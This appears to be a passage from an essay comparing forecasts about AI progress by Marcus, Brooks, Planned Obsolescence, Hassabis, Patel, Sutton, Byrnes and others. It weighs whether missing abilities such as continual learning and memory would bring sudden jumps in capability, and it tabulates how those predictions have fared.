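At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had done more than four of the ten tasks, "or maybe any". The range from none to four shows how much the outcome will depend on the judges, who have broad discretion.

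### Brooks's next big thing

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. Brooks (2026) counts this as correct in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, because large language models took off in 2023 and the key paper behind them dated from 2017. He admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be, and around the start of 2023 he thought it might be neurosymbolic AI.

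Brooks predicted the date well, but it is less clear whether language models are "beyond" deep learning. He himself describes them as deep networks with many more layers. By that description, the forecast came true only because the field found a better way to use deep learning, without having to replace it.

He expected a conversational agent that keeps long-term context to be on the market in 2025, which was too optimistic. He thinks language models will need some form of memory for events, and probably continuous updating, before they can keep such context.

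Many of Brooks's other predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they come true even if it never happens. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared two of these correct 18 months early because he was confident that no robot would be helping old people wash and get out of bed, or carrying parcels from the van into the house, before 2028. He also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived but that he doesn't fully accept. It includes Waymo's driverless taxis, because people still help the cars remotely.

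### Sooner or later than forecast?

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten predictions the blog made in January about what AI would do by the end of the year. Five were given a probability of about 80% and five about 20%, which implies that about five would come true. By mid-August, AI had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two more were arguable. One of these was writing a mathematical paper good enough for a top journal. Models had settled more than a dozen open questions, but perhaps couldn't explain their results well enough.

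According to the blog, milestones arrived 30% to 50% faster than predicted, though the number reached is only slightly ahead of an even pace. Its most interesting case is organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. AI seemed able to do each part of the job, but nobody had documented an AI organising the whole party.

| Forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vitor: image composition remains unsolved | June 2025 | Closed sooner |
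| Alexander: a few months' research will mostly fix it | Soon after June 2022 | Closed later |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Late |
| Brooks: next big thing after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | 2023, if language models count |
| Brooks: conversational agent with long-term context | 2025 | Late, by his own verdict |
| Planned Obsolescence: Pokémon, and the hardest Olympiad problem | 80% each by the end of 2026 | Both by July 2026 |

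In these seven results, gaps closed later than forecast three times, sooner once, and within the stated period three times. Seven results are too few to establish a rate, and they aren't a fair sample. People bet when they feel strongly, and Brooks and Planned Obsolescence graded their own forecasts, Planned Obsolescence with help from two AI models. Marcus also graded himself, counting 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 as correct. Planned Obsolescence notes that it chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Surveys in which many people answer the same questions, like the one behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, are a better way to judge forecasters.

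The bets also say nothing about usefulness. Marcus could lose to Brundage without anybody learning whether the eighth task made AI suddenly more valuable.

### Hassabis's one or two breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*. In January he told Kantrowitz that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He suggested continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term planning. Today's models stop learning when training ends, while people keep learning and store only what matters. DeepMind's game-playing programs could keep improving through play, but nobody knew whether the same methods would work in the messier real world. In February, according to Sharma, he added consistency, because experts don't usually fail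 at easy problems in their own field.

Hassabis was less certain than the phrase about breakthroughs suggests. He said it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but he leaned towards thinking it wouldn't. He did not forecast a jump when the breakthroughs came. His standard for AGI is very high, since it includes inventing a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art.

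His forecast for AGI has changed much more than his list of missing pieces. In January he put AGI five to ten years away. Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that after stepping down in August, he expected it within two to three. But the gaps he named in April, listed in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, were nearly the same as those he named in January. Perhaps he expects the breakthroughs sooner, or thinks less depends on them. Tom's Guide attributes his shorter timeline partly to progress in agents, and notes that he admitted using some urgent language to make governments pay attention.

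### Patel on learning a job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the most explicit recent prediction that a missing piece would produce a jump. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he predicted that solving continual learning would cause a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models, because copies of a model could learn every job in the economy and pool what they learned. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending him away, and giving written notes to the next student, a method that would never produce a saxophonist, whatever the notes said.

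Six months later he had largely withdrawn the forecast of a jump. He now expected a lab to release a weak version, competitors to copy it, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. That is close to Christiano's view that poor versions come first.

Patel still held that missing ability, rather than slow adoption, limits the value of AI. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he argued that companies would quickly adopt a model that could do these workers' jobs. Even Anthropic's revenue is still tiny by comparison. But adoption matters too. Reasoning models were already available, but very few free ChatGPT users tried one until GPT-5 made it convenient by choosing for them when to reason.

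His 2025 essay makes two testable forecasts. He would have taken even bets that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes, including chasing people for missing invoices, and that by 2032 it could learn office jobs as easily as people do.

Partial versions of memory are already available. ChatGPT has been able to use a user's earlier conversations since 2025, and in January 2026 Google released Personal Intelligence, which gives its assistant access to a user's own data. Hassabis called Personal Intelligence "baby steps" because it gives the model information without changing the model itself. Neither release produced a visible jump in use. ChatGPT grew quickly in spring 2025, but its new image generator came out at almost the same time and may explain the growth.

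### Sutton, Byrnes and Yudkowsky

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, thinks language models learn in the wrong way. He told Patel in September 2025 that they learn to predict what a person would say, while an animal learns what happens when it acts. Without a goal, he argued, a model can't judge whether an action is right, so it can't learn from ordinary experience. He wants systems that learn continually, with no separate training phase, and thinks a machine that understood the world as well as a squirrel does would be most of the way to human intelligence. Reasoning models partly match what he wants, since they learn from rewards for their own attempts, but they stop learning when training ends. Sutton expects large gains from his approach but doesn't say they will come suddenly.

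Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, expects a jump in AI capability. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) he argued that people created language, science and industry with nobody to imitate, and that a fairly simple learning algorithm in the brain made this possible. He thinks language models mostly borrow what people have already worked out. He guesses that going from a brain-like algorithm that still seems unimportant to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of further research.

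This is a detailed version of Tyre's second world, and it includes an answer to Christiano. Early versions of the algorithm would exist, but few people would care about them because language models would do everything better. The problem is that a lack of impressive precursors then supports the theory. Language models that settle open mathematical questions are some evidence against a strict reading of "borrowing", although Byrnes could reply that people had posed the questions. Brooks forecasts that researchers will explore many alternatives to present neural networks, with no clear winner by 2036.

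In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky made a "wild guess" that AI would surpass humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". By including zero, he allowed that nothing might be missing.

### A profile with a zero in it

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It tests models separately on ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points, rather than naming a single missing piece. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

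Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which resembles the second premise of the missing-piece argument. Their scoring, however, adds abilities together, so perfect memory storage would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 67%. In the toy formula U = a × b × c, a zero for memory would make the whole system worthless. People paid for GPT-5 despite its zero for memory storage, so memory can't be a necessary factor in all useful work. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can disguise a gap, for example by giving a model a very long text to read in place of a memory. They don't forecast what will happen when the gap closes.

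### The view that nothing is missing

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, told Patel in May 2025 that existing methods could automate most office work within about five years, even if progress in algorithms stopped, provided companies collected enough training data for each job. Patel replied that a job contains too many small, peculiar tasks for anyone to prepare a model for each in advance. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index supports Douglas and Bricken's view, although better tools and larger budgets also helped raise the scores. Alexander takes a similar view for a more general reason. He thinks that what people call real understanding is matching deeper patterns, and that the remaining difference between people and machines is one of degree.

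| Who | What is missing | On arrival | Test offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A brain-like learning algorithm | Jump | Little to observe beforehand |
| Yudkowsky | Zero to two breakthroughs | Jump possible | None |
| Patel, June 2025 | Learning on the job | Jump in value | Business taxes by 2028; office jobs by 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | The same | Gradual | Revenue compared with wages |
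| Hassabis | One or two breakthroughs | No jump forecast | Discoveries and art at the level of the greatest people |
| Sutton | Learning from experience | Large gains, no stated jump | None with a date |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Several abilities, above all memory storage | No forecast | Ten sets of tests |
| Douglas and Bricken | Mainly data for each job | Gradual | Most office work by about 2030 |

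LeCun expects gradual progress from world models, which puts him in the lower half. Aschenbrenner is closer to Patel's first position because he expects "somewhat discontinuous" gains from a remote worker by the end of 2027.

The people who expect the largest jumps offer the weakest tests of their views. This may be partly unavoidable, since anyone who could describe the missing algorithm precisely enough to test it would be well on the way to building it. Byrnes could still make his view easier to check by naming tasks he thinks language models will never do and agreeing on dates and a panel of judges, as Marcus did with Brundage.
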